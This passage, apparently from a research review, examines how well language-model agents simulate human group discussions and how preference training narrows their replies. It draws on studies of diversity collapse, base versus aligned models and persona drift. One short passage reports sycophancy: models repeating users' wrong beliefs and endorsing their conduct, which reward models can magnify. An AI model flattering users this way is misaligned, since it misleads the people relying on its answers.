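A less obvious weakness of comparing each simulated group with its human counterpart is that the human group held its discussion only once. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, make this point about individuals. The same person may answer the same question differently on another day, so a recorded answer is only one of those the person might have given. If someone would choose salary over job security 60 per cent of the time, a model that always chooses salary will match the record more often than one that reproduces the 60–40 split.

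The same goes for groups. If every human group had a 51.1 per cent chance of reaching consensus, a simulation with the same chance would match the recorded outcome 50.0 per cent of the time (0.511² + 0.489²). A simulation that always reached consensus would match it 51.1 per cent of the time, so scoring by matches would favour the worse simulation. Real groups differ in how likely they are to agree, which a good simulation can predict, but scoring by matches could still favour a worse one. Shao avoids this problem by comparing the overall rates at which people and agents reach consensus.

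To make up for the lack of repeated observations, Wang and colleagues asked 193 people to assign probabilities to the possible answers to 100 questions. This method is only as accurate as people's knowledge of their own inclinations. It would be harder to use with a group, because members cannot easily estimate how a discussion might have gone.

### What a sound validation needs

Shao proposes six checks for anyone using simulated groups as evidence about human deliberation:

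- Score people and agents on a like-for-like basis, allowing for people who stay silent and for the difference between a carried-over answer and one that the program demands.
- Register the plan in advance and test the simulation on human groups that played no part in adjusting it.
- Where a task has a correct answer, report agreement on right and wrong answers separately.
- Report how many participants spoke and how many stayed silent.
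- Disclose the model, its version, the prompts and any other instructions or memory given to the agents.
- Repeat the test on tasks that differ in how objective they are.

According to Shao, each of these would have exposed the mismatch in the card puzzle. That claim is too strong for the fifth. Publishing a prompt lets others check whether the result holds with a different prompt, but it does not show how people would have behaved. Shao's study only partly meets the sixth, because its subjective task involved just 20 students.

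The registered plan also needs a standard for success. Shao counted a result as reproduced only if the human figure fell within the simulation's 95 per cent confidence interval. By this rule, the simulation failed on group improvement as well as consensus. Members' average accuracy rose in 41.0 per cent of human groups, compared with 60.7 per cent of chat-mode groups and 85.3 per cent of reasoning-mode groups. However, a smaller simulation has a wider interval, so it passes more easily. It would be safer to decide beforehand how large an error is acceptable and to require enough groups to detect it.

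These checks mostly concern how discussions end, but two groups can reach the same result in very different ways. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) argues that this matters especially when testing interventions, such as those meant to reduce polarisation. If agents change their minds for different reasons from people, an intervention that works on agents may fail on people.

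Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, offer four measures of the discussion process, calculated from each agent's position in every round. Among these, *engagement* is the average size of agents' changes of position, and *responsiveness* measures whether those changes bring an agent closer to the others' average position. In both, a change counts for more if a language model judges that the agent justified it well. *Influence asymmetry* measures how unevenly influence is spread, where an agent has influence when another agent moves towards the first agent's previous position. It runs from 0, when all agents have equal influence, to 1, when one agent has all of it.

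*Balance* measures whether a group converges gradually. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

(1 − largest drop in spread in one round / total drop in spread) × (1 − reversals / (rounds − 2))

where a reversal is a switch between converging and diverging. If the standard deviation of a group's opinions goes from 1.6 to 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the largest drop is a third of the total and there are no reversals, so balance is 0.67. If it falls from 1.6 to 0.4 in one round and stays there, balance is 0.

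Pitre and colleagues tested the measures by sabotaging debates. When one agent dominated, the asymmetry score worsened by 83 per cent, more than any other score. When the group settled early on one view, the balance score fell by 76 per cent. They also asked people to choose the better debate in 60 pairs on city planning and 60 on politics. The combined measures matched the human majority's choice 70 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 63 per cent for a language model judge and 51 to 57 per cent for checking which debate reached consensus. Part of this agreement comes from the instructions, which asked people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, the qualities the measures are designed to capture.

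The measures describe good deliberation, though, and a faithful simulation of people should often score badly. Agents that always move towards the group would score well on responsiveness, but this is how the agents in *DEBATE* differed from people. Balance also gives odd scores to groups that hardly converge, and many human groups hardly converge. If the spread falls from 1.6 to 1.3 and then rises to 1.5 for two rounds, balance is −1, which is worse than for the group that collapsed at once. To test fidelity, researchers would need to calculate the same scores for human groups on the same task and check whether the simulated scores have a similar average and vary by a similar amount.

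*Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) compares human and simulated conversations by using a language model to mark ten types of inconsistent or uncollaborative behaviour, turn by turn. To check the model's work, five doctoral students marked some of the same conversations without knowing which were human. A simulation with too little of this behaviour counts as inaccurate, even if readers would find it more pleasant than a human conversation.

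## How preference training narrows what a model says

Preference training makes a model more likely to give the replies that raters like and less likely to give others. Some replies practically disappear, even though many raters would have chosen them. If objections are among these, agents will seldom disagree, even where people in the same position would. The mathematics of the training shows how this could happen, and studies of preference data and of models at different stages of training give some idea of the extent to which it does.

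### From ratings to probabilities

Once raters have compared replies to the same prompt, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every reply a score, or reward, so that differences in reward predict the raters' choices. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

A reply wins half the time against one with an equal reward and 73 per cent of the time against one whose reward is 1 point lower.

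Finally, developers adjust the original model so that its replies earn a higher average reward. The model could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so they subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a number β (beta) multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's replies. The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed. A small β lets the model change a lot for a small gain in reward.

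*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short derivation of the best balance between reward and penalty:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model, but is designed to reach the same optimum.

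Suppose that an agent can answer a proposal with agreement, a hedge or opposition, and that β is 0.25. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Reply | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward / β) | Old probability × exp(reward / β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.5 | 1 | 54.6 | 27.3 | 78.3% |
| Hedge | 0.3 | 0.8 | 24.5 | 7.4 | 21.1% |
| Opposition | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6% |

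Opposition falls from 20 per cent of replies to about 0.6 per cent. If four agents speak independently, the chance that at least one objects falls from 59 per cent (1 − 0.8⁴) to about 2 per cent (1 − 0.9943⁴). Agents in a simulation read one another's messages, so they are not independent, but the calculation shows how a change in individual replies can greatly change a group.

The raters in this example prefer agreement much less strongly than the result suggests. With a gap of 1 point, they would still choose opposition over agreement 27 per cent of the time, which gives odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of agreement. Training multiplies the model's own odds in favour of agreement by 2.7 to the power 1/β, which is about 55 here. With a β of 1, opposition would keep a 9 per cent share, and the chance of an objection among four speakers would be 31 per cent. With a β of 0.1, opposition would fall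 to 0.002 per cent. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites earlier research showing that training on a single reward can amplify majority preferences to near-total dominance.

The penalty stops the model from agreeing every time. In the example, constant agreement would score 0.83 (a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.17), compared with 0.89 for the optimum and 0.74 for the original model.

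### Is the narrowing built in?

*Diversity collapse*, also known as mode collapse, is the narrowing of a model's range of outputs during post-training. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard objective often produces a very narrow range even when a model optimises it perfectly. One reason is that small gaps in reward become huge gaps in probability. With a weak KL penalty (their example is a β of 0.001), a reward gap of only 0.01 between two outputs multiplies the odds of the higher-reward one by about 22,000.

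They also point out that when two replies earn the same reward, training does not change their relative odds. A good but unusual reply therefore stays unusual, and weakening the penalty does not make it more common. In the example above, if raters liked opposition as much as agreement, the model would still agree two and a half times as often as it objected. But equal rewards alone do not narrow the range of replies, so the paper's title is a little too strong. The objective causes collapse under certain conditions, such as a weak penalty, which GX-Chen and colleagues consider common.

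*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that the penalty prevents collapse because a reply's probability never falls to zero if it starts above zero. This is true if collapse means that replies become impossible. But 400 replies from the trained model in the example would be expected to include about two objections instead of 80, and a smaller simulation might well produce none.

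Training also only approximates the optimum, which may narrow the model's outputs further. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that cannot exactly represent the ideal spread of outputs. When β is small, training favours the achievable spread that earns the most reward, even if it loses much of the original variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that maximising average reward itself causes collapse, and that a weak penalty is therefore only part of the explanation.

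### What raters reward

The formula applies to any rewards, so it predicts agreeable agents only if raters prefer agreeable replies. Bian and colleagues looked for this preference in two public datasets: PRISM, in which people scored replies from 0 to 100, and UltraFeedback, in which an AI model scored them from 0 to 10. They classed replies scored above the midpoint as preferred and those scored below it as dispreferred, which gave them about 137,000 replies from PRISM and 512,000 from UltraFeedback. In both datasets, the preferred replies were more positive in tone and closer in meaning to their prompts, and both differences were larger in PRISM.

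For an ordinary chatbot, staying close to the prompt mostly means staying on topic. But in a simulated discussion, the prompt contains the other agents' messages, so the same habit could lead an agent to repeat them. This might help explain the repetition in the simulated chatrooms.

Splitting scores at the midpoint is crude because it compares replies to different prompts. A question about a war may get gloomier replies and lower scores than a request for a birthday poem, even if raters have no preference for cheerful replies. A positive tone is also not the same as agreement, since people can disagree cheerfully.

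Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, made a better-controlled comparison. From a preference dataset called HelpSteer, they took 6,874 pairs of replies in which both replies answered the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. They measured how typical each reply was by the probability that a base model assigned to its words. Raters tended to judge the more typical reply more helpful, a tendency that Zhang and colleagues call *typicality bias*. They describe it with this formula, leaving out a noise term:

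reward = true usefulness + α × log(old probability)

Here α (alpha) is the strength of the bias. They estimated it at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. When several replies are equally useful, putting this reward into the earlier formula makes the new probability proportional to the old probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α and β are equal, the power is 2, and a mix of 50 per cent agreement, 30 per cent hedging and 20 per cent opposition would become 65.8, 23.7 and 10.5 per cent. The share of opposition nearly halves even though it is as useful as agreement.

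Some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for clearer writing, since two equally correct replies can still differ in quality. Typicality bias also explains why replies are similar better than why they are polite, because it favours whatever the base model was most likely to write, which may be an insult if the reply is part of a forum quarrel.

Sycophancy links raters' tastes to agreement more directly. Bian and colleagues say that preference training reinforces it, citing *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) by Sharma and colleagues. They describe sycophantic models as repeating users' beliefs even when the beliefs are wrong, and as protecting users' feelings by validating their emotions or endorsing their conduct. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests how a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model. If the replies that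 raters chose differ even slightly from those they rejected in some superficial feature, the reward model can learn to rely on that feature, which magnifies the original difference.

These findings concern what a model says to its user, and may not apply to what agents say to each other. Shao's reasoning-mode agents, for example, moved towards the correct answer more often than towards the majority.

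### How much each stage removes

In an early study, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's replies less varied, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. Some developers have since released copies of their models saved after each stage of training, which lets researchers see at which stage the variety is lost.

Zhang and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 to continue poems, and measured diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between its continuations. Diversity was 45.4 per cent for the base model, 20.8 per cent after instruction tuning and 10.8 per cent after DPO. Instruction tuning, which makes no direct use of raters' preferences, accounted for about 70 per cent of the total drop.

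Karouzos and colleagues carried out a more detailed study of the seven-billion-parameter models in the Olmo 3 family. They generated 16 replies to each prompt on 15 tasks, from summarising news to answering questions about contested values. Three lines of models start from the same base model:

- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million worked examples of reasoning written by only two other models, and then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
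- **Instruct** started from Think's first stage and learned from examples with a wider range of sources, before its own DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero** went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table shows how each stage changed the variety of meanings in the replies, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Model line | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
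|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO reduced variety much more in Instruct than in Think, probably because Think had little variety left. Instruct's first figure includes the variety lost in Think's first stage, some of which the broader examples restored. The results suggest that the training data matter as much as the method. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that training on example replies can leave a model with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the dataset.

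This dependence on data may also explain a conflicting result. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in one test produced answers that all meant essentially the same thing. Preference training therefore accounts for some of the loss of diversity, but not all of it.

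Reinforcement learning reduced diversity only slightly in RL-Zero, which had no earlier preference training and was rewarded mainly for answers that a program could check. The loss can still be large on particular tasks. On school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's diversity by 37 per cent of the base model's level, as more of its answers used the most common correct method.

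None of these studies isolates the effect of safety training. Developers mix safety examples into the other training stages, so measuring it would require training the same model with and without those examples. Until somebody does this, the idea that safety training in particular makes agents avoid conflict remains a guess.

### What disappears

The loss of variety affects meaning more than wording. Across the Olmo tasks, 16 replies from the base model contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct ideas, compared with 1.8 after post-training, while vocabulary stayed as varied or became more so. A researcher who checked only whether agents used different words could therefore conclude that a group was diverse when its members were making the same point.

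In the Think line, diversity fell most on questions about values and commonly believed falsehoods, by nearly 80 per cent. Karouzos and colleagues also used a program that classifies whether one reply contradicts or implies another. On value questions, Think's replies still contradicted one another more than they implied one another, while Instruct's did not. This is the closest these measurements come to capturing disagreement, and it suggests that Instruct's positions had narrowed as well as its phrasing. Think's contradictions could reflect a real range of positions or incoherence. Either way, they come from one model answering the same question repeatedly, not from agents in a discussion.

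Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, which developers want to remove. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83 per cent of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38 per cent on a set of programming problems. In creative writing, the number of distinct ideas fell from 6.9 to 2.6 after post-training, but another model rated the post-trained models' stories above the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

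Random choice is an extreme case. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to pick among equally likely options gave the same one more than 94 per cent of the time. In some cases, the most likely option was over a million times as likely as an alternative. Raising the temperature to 2 would only reduce odds of a million to one to a thousand to one. If replies are this concentrated, an agent playing someone who would object to a proposal one time in five may object every time or never, and running the simulation again will not recover the missing variation.

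The format of the prompt may also contribute. Aligned models normally receive conversations in a *chat template*, a fixed layout that marks where each turn begins and ends. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that Yun and colleagues (2025) showed that such templates reinforce diversity collapse by restricting the range of outputs during training. The template cannot explain everything, since Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* that base models predicted people's choices in repeated games better than aligned models did even when both received plain text.

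Removing the written reasoning of Olmo's Think models also left their final answers about as similar to one another as before, though their accuracy on difficult problems fell sharply. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing comes from the model's parameters, not from reasoning before answering.

### Sameness across models

Different chatbots may also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor involving time, 50 times each. They reported that the replies formed "just two primary clusters", in which time was a river or a weaver, and concluded that developers would have to address this sameness in training.

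In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the replies and weavers in 13.6 per cent. There were also many rarer metaphors, mostly from a few models that offered several at once. In replies from 43 models that the original researchers shared, the figures were 90.2 and 3.3 per cent, so both sets had one dominant metaphor rather than two. Replies about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

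The standard of comparison is a more serious problem. *Artificial Hivemind* treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compared replies to the same prompt with replies to unrelated prompts, which have little in common anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues compared replies that expressed different ideas in answer to the same prompt, and between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But neither study asked people to write metaphors, and many people would probably also compare time to a river. Chatbots from different companies also learn from much of the same text, so their similarity may not come from post-training.

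### The assistant behind the persona

Personas should restore some variety, since the model plays a different character in each one. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how far models depart from their usual character. They had three open models, from Google, Alibaba and Meta, answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, including a lawyer, a jester and a ghost. They recorded each model's internal activity, averaged it for each role, and looked for the main ways the roles differed.

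In all three models, the biggest difference was between roles that resemble a helpful assistant, such as a consultant or reviewer, and roles that do not, such as a hermit or bard. Each model's default character was very close to the assistant-like extreme. Lu and colleagues define the *assistant axis* as the direction from the average role to this default character. Traits such as calm, patience and diplomacy were close to the default, while pettiness, sarcasm and zeal were far from it. The quarrelsome members of a human group therefore seem to be among the hardest for a model to play while staying near its default character.

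Models often still identified as an AI when their assigned role was close to the default assistant. Lu and colleagues instructed Qwen 3 to be an economist and asked where it came from, and it replied that Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed its internal activity away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing a model too far made it mystical or theatrical, so this is not a simple way to produce a convincing human.

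Kang and colleagues cite this research by Lu and colleagues as locating diversity collapse in an assistant axis that persists under persona prompts. This claim goes beyond the evidence, because Lu and colleagues did not measure how varied the models' replies were, and they chose 50 roles close to the assistant for the identity test. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default character, and they found that emotional conversations could draw models away from it without any persona prompt.

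The axis comes partly from pre-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from aligned versions of two models and used it to push the corresponding base models towards the assistant end. The base models' self-descriptions then used words like friendly, kind or helpful more often, and those from Google's model used words like anxious, impatient or stubborn less often. Lu and colleagues infer that the assistant came mainly from helpful human characters that the base models had learned from their training text, and that post-training added other associations, such as being an AI.

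## Base models and aligned models compared as stand-ins for people

A model with a narrower range of replies is not necessarily a worse stand-in for people, since some of the replies it has lost may be ones hardly anyone would give. To check, researchers have to compare both a base model and the aligned model built from it with the same human behaviour. The two models have the same design and size and learned from the same original text, so if one imitates people better, the reason must be either post-training or a difference in how the researchers prompted them. If the models came from two companies, differences in training text could also explain the result. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) goes further by giving both models the same opening text to continue, at the same length.

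Comparing a base model with its aligned version tests post-training as a whole, so it cannot show whether instruction tuning, preference training or safety training made the aligned model a worse stand-in for people. The comparison is also possible only when the developer has released the base model, which rules out most commercial chatbots.

### Predicting choices in repeated games

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 matched pairs from 23 model families on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds:

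- **Bargaining** (1,788 decisions): two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round.
- **Persuasion** (3,180): a seller who profits from every sale, whether or not the product is any good, tries to convince a buyer over 20 rounds.
- **Negotiation** (1,182): a buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and either can accept, refuse or trade with somebody else.
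- **Matrix games** (3,900): players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, or a game in which both want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, ten times.

The models predicted people's decisions instead of playing the game themselves. The researchers gave each model the rules and the game so far, then looked up the probability it assigned to each possible decision as the next word. If a model gave "accept" a probability of 0.6 and "reject" 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 spread over other words, its prediction was a 67 per cent chance of acceptance (0.6/0.9). A model counted as better if its predictions correlated more strongly with people's actual decisions.

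Comparing 120 pairs of base and aligned models on four kinds of game could have given 480 comparisons. Shapira and colleagues left out comparisons where either model put less than 80 per cent of its probability on valid answers, or where neither model's predictions reached a correlation of 0.3 with human decisions. The base model predicted human decisions better in 213 of the remaining 235. The table also shows tests in which the aligned model did better.

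| Test | Base model won | Aligned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Persuasion, first round only | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The 235 comparisons are not independent, because 97 of them involve Qwen models. But base models also won most of the comparisons within each of the seven largest families, with results ranging from 17–0 for Llama to 5–3 for the small SmolLM models. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's correlation with human decisions was typically 0.36 higher in bargaining and 0.43 higher in negotiation, but only 0.11 higher in the matrix games. The advantage was smaller among the smallest models.

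Prompt format could have caused the base models' advantage, because they received plain text while the aligned models received the chat template they were trained on. Base models still won 5 comparisons for every one they lost when both received plain text, and 5.3 when both received the chat template. The ratio in the main test was 9.7, so format may account for some of the advantage, but not most of it. Rewording the prompt made little difference. Base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten versions of the bargaining and negotiation prompts, including one that told the model to predict what a human would do and one that told it to be selfish.

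### What people approve of and what they do

Aligned models did better when there was no history to take into account. They won 4.1 to 1 on 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, and they came out ahead on all 12 types of game. They also won 2.2 to 1 on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60 per cent chance of $10 against an 80 per cent chance of $7. In the longer games, they won the first round and then lost heavily from the second round on, by 82 to 4 in bargaining. (The first-round margins in persuasion and negotiation are small enough to be due to chance.)

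Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment teaches a model what people approve of, which often differs from what they do. Raters reward replies that are cooperative, fair and sensible. People may well behave sensibly when they face a simple choice for the first time, but after several rounds they also retaliate, bluff and hold grudges. The results from games played once offer some support for this. The standard textbook prediction for such games is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The equilibrium predicted people's choices fairly well, with a correlation of 0.62. Its correlation with aligned models' predictions was 0.41, compared with 0.28 for base models.

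The reversal is also evidence against the idea that post-training simply damages a model's knowledge of people, since that should have made the model worse at everything. Games played only once appear in many textbooks, and post-training may make a model better at recalling the textbook answers. Shapira and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the result.

A group discussion is more like the longer games, because each remark responds to earlier ones. If the result carries over, an aligned agent might start with a believable opinion but then react to other people's opinions in ways that people would not. This would fit the evidence from *DEBATE*, where the excess agreement seemed to start with how agents responded to individual partners.

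This result may not carry over to group discussion. The people in these games were playing against language models. Those in the first three games were not told so, and those in the matrix games knew only that it was possible. Their decisions therefore show how people respond to a language model's offers and arguments, which may differ from how they respond to one another. The models also predicted one decision at a time, always from the true record of the game, and wrote nothing, so a base model that predicts choices well might still write remarks that derail a discussion.

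### Hundreds of psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested matched pairs on a much wider range of behaviour. Their collection, Psych-201, presents hundreds of psychology experiments as text, with 25.9 million responses by 208,021 people. A model scores well if it gives a high probability to what each person did. Base models scored higher than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison.

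Binz and colleagues found that post-training worsened the fit to human responses slightly on average, by a Cohen's *d* of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and 0.2 conventionally counts as small. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, the loss grew from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5, even though the base models got better at predicting people. Findings from older aligned models may therefore understate the problem in newer ones, at least in this family.

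The loss was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's mental shortcuts and biases from text, and that training a model to reason correctly then overwrites them. The card puzzle in Shao's replay is also a reasoning task, and the agents in reasoning mode found the right cards far more often than people did.

A post-trained model might also score badly just because it is overconfident. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose option A and the model gives A a probability of 99 per cent. The model would be right about the most common choice but would score very poorly on the other 30 per cent of people. If overconfidence were the whole explanation, post-trained models would identify the most common response at least as often as base models do. They did so less often, so they must also be wrong about which responses are common.

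These results seem to conflict with those from the lottery choices and single games, where aligned models predicted people better. One possible reason is that each Psych-201 transcript covers a whole session, so the model can usually learn from the person's earlier responses before predicting the next one, as in the repeated games. The scoring also differs, because correlation penalises overconfidence less heavily than a score based on the probability of each response.

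### Questions on which people disagree

Surveys provide another test, because researchers can compare the whole spread of people's answers with the spread that a model predicts. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas and personality tests. It measured errors by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions. This distance is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

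Suppose 50, 30 and 20 per cent of people choose the three answers to a question, and a model predicts 80, 15 and 5. The differences are 30, 15 and 15 percentage points, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.30. An uninformed guess of a third for each answer would do better, with a distance of 0.17. If the true split were 90, 5 and 5 per cent, the model's prediction would have a distance of only 0.10, compared with 0.57 for the uninformed guess. Confident predictions therefore do worse when people are more divided.

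The benchmark converts these distances into a score, where 100 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting an even split. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten of the 45 models scored below 0.

Hu and colleagues then examined how the effect of instruction tuning varied with human disagreement in 13 matched pairs. They measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if people are spread evenly across the answers. Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on the questions with the most agreement. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement increased (correlation of −0.94 after grouping questions by entropy) and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which base models did better. On a question with two answers, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, so the base models' advantage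 would be limited to questions that divide people more evenly than that. Researchers also tend to choose such questions for simulated discussions.

Hu and colleagues estimate that instruction tuning improved scores by 4.7 points on average. This combines a 6.5-point gain, which they attribute mainly to better instruction following, with a 1.7-point loss because the predictions became too narrow. The effect varied with model size. Instruction tuning raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 1.2 to 16.6 but lowered that of the 8-billion version from 4.1 to −0.2.

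The average gain is hard to interpret because the two kinds of model did different tasks. Hu and colleagues measured the probability that base models assigned to each answer, as Shapira and colleagues did, but asked instruction-tuned models to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each answer. When they measured the instruction-tuned models' probabilities instead, every model they tried scored much lower, and many fell far below 0. Some of the estimated gain may therefore come from how they asked the question.

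This matters for simulated discussions, where an agent gives its own answer instead of percentages. The questions also had no conversation before or after them.

### The next turn in a conversation

Kang and colleagues took real conversations from five collections, stopped each one just before a person's turn, and had models write that turn eight times. One collection comes from Reddit, and two, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, contain people's conversations with chatbots. In the other two, one person helps another book restaurants and find attractions (MultiWOZ) or plan a day out (DialOp).

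Their first measure compares a model's perplexity on human replies with its perplexity on its own replies. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is when predicting text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. A model that had learned exactly how people reply would write replies like theirs, so its perplexity would be about the same on both. The table shows the perplexities for Reddit.

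| Model | Base: human replies | Base: own replies | Aligned: human replies | Aligned: own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 19.3 | 23.2 | 6.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 | 17.2 | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 | 16.5 | 32.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 | 21.2 | 86.0 | 3.3 |

After post-training, the larger Qwen models could predict their own next words almost with certainty, but they predicted human replies far less well than before. Mistral changed much less, so the damage depends on how a developer trains the model. Kang and colleagues describe base models as predicting their own replies and people's nearly equally well. That overstates the similarity, because on Reddit every base model's own replies were 22 to 61 per cent harder for it to predict than people's. This may mean that base models' replies wander more than people's do.

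The second measure, *MAUVE*, compares all of a model's replies with all of the human ones. A program uses a text encoder to group the replies by meaning, then compares how often human and model replies fall into each group. The score drops if a model misses kinds of reply that people give, or gives kinds that people rarely give. A score of 1 means that the two sets are indistinguishable by this method. Each cell in the table gives the base model's score followed by the aligned model's.

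| Collection | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97, 0.69 | 0.97, 0.90 | 0.97, 0.77 |
| WildChat | 0.86, 0.78 | 0.97, 0.62 | 0.97, 0.50 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.82, 0.76 | 0.95, 0.70 | 0.95, 0.60 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.62, 0.35 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.71, 0.75 |
| DialOp | 0.46, 0.39 | 0.59, 0.49 | 0.56, 0.40 |

The base models did clearly better than the aligned ones in open conversation, but less consistently when the speaker had a task. On MultiWOZ, Mistral's two versions tied, and the aligned Qwen2.5 model was slightly better than its base version. The aligned Qwen2.5 also came closer to people in how often it made requests, gave information or thanked the other speaker. None of the models did very well on the two task collections, so skipping post-training is not enough to make a model a realistic speaker.

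The Reddit replies also show the effect of diversity collapse. In eight attempts at the same turn, the base Qwen2.5 model produced the equivalent of 6.4 replies with distinct meanings, while the aligned model produced 4.1.

Aligned models also put more of their wishes into each message than people or base models do. In one example from DialOp, a person planning a trip has a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating because of Covid. When the helper asks "Hi, how are you doing today?", both the person and the base model say they are fine and thank the helper. The aligned model answers that it is in town for the day and would like recommendations, preferably Covid-friendly places with outdoor seating. On average, aligned models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 of the listed wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. These counts exaggerate the gap somewhat,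 because aligned models tend to copy the list's wording, which makes their wishes easier for the labelling model to detect.

This supports the idea that aligned agents treat their persona as instructions to carry out, as they seemed to do with anger in the simulated disputes. In a group discussion, the same habit would lead agents to announce their positions at once, while people may wait to share theirs or never do so. However, Kang and colleagues prompted the two kinds of model differently. They told the aligned models to simulate a user but gave the base models only a transcript to continue, so the instruction itself may have encouraged some of this behavior.

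Post-training may also increase repetition. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared single replies to a message from eight matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. In every pair, the instruction-tuned model's reply was closer in meaning to the message than the base model's. But all sixteen models stayed closer to the message than people did, in both wording and meaning, so some of the echoing in simulated discussions would probably occur even without post-training.

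### Replies that a classifier finds hard to detect

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human judge of a Turing test with a classifier. Nine open models wrote one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, each imitating a particular user described in the prompt. The researchers trained the classifier on equal numbers of human and simulated replies and tested it on new ones. The classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time for every model on every site.

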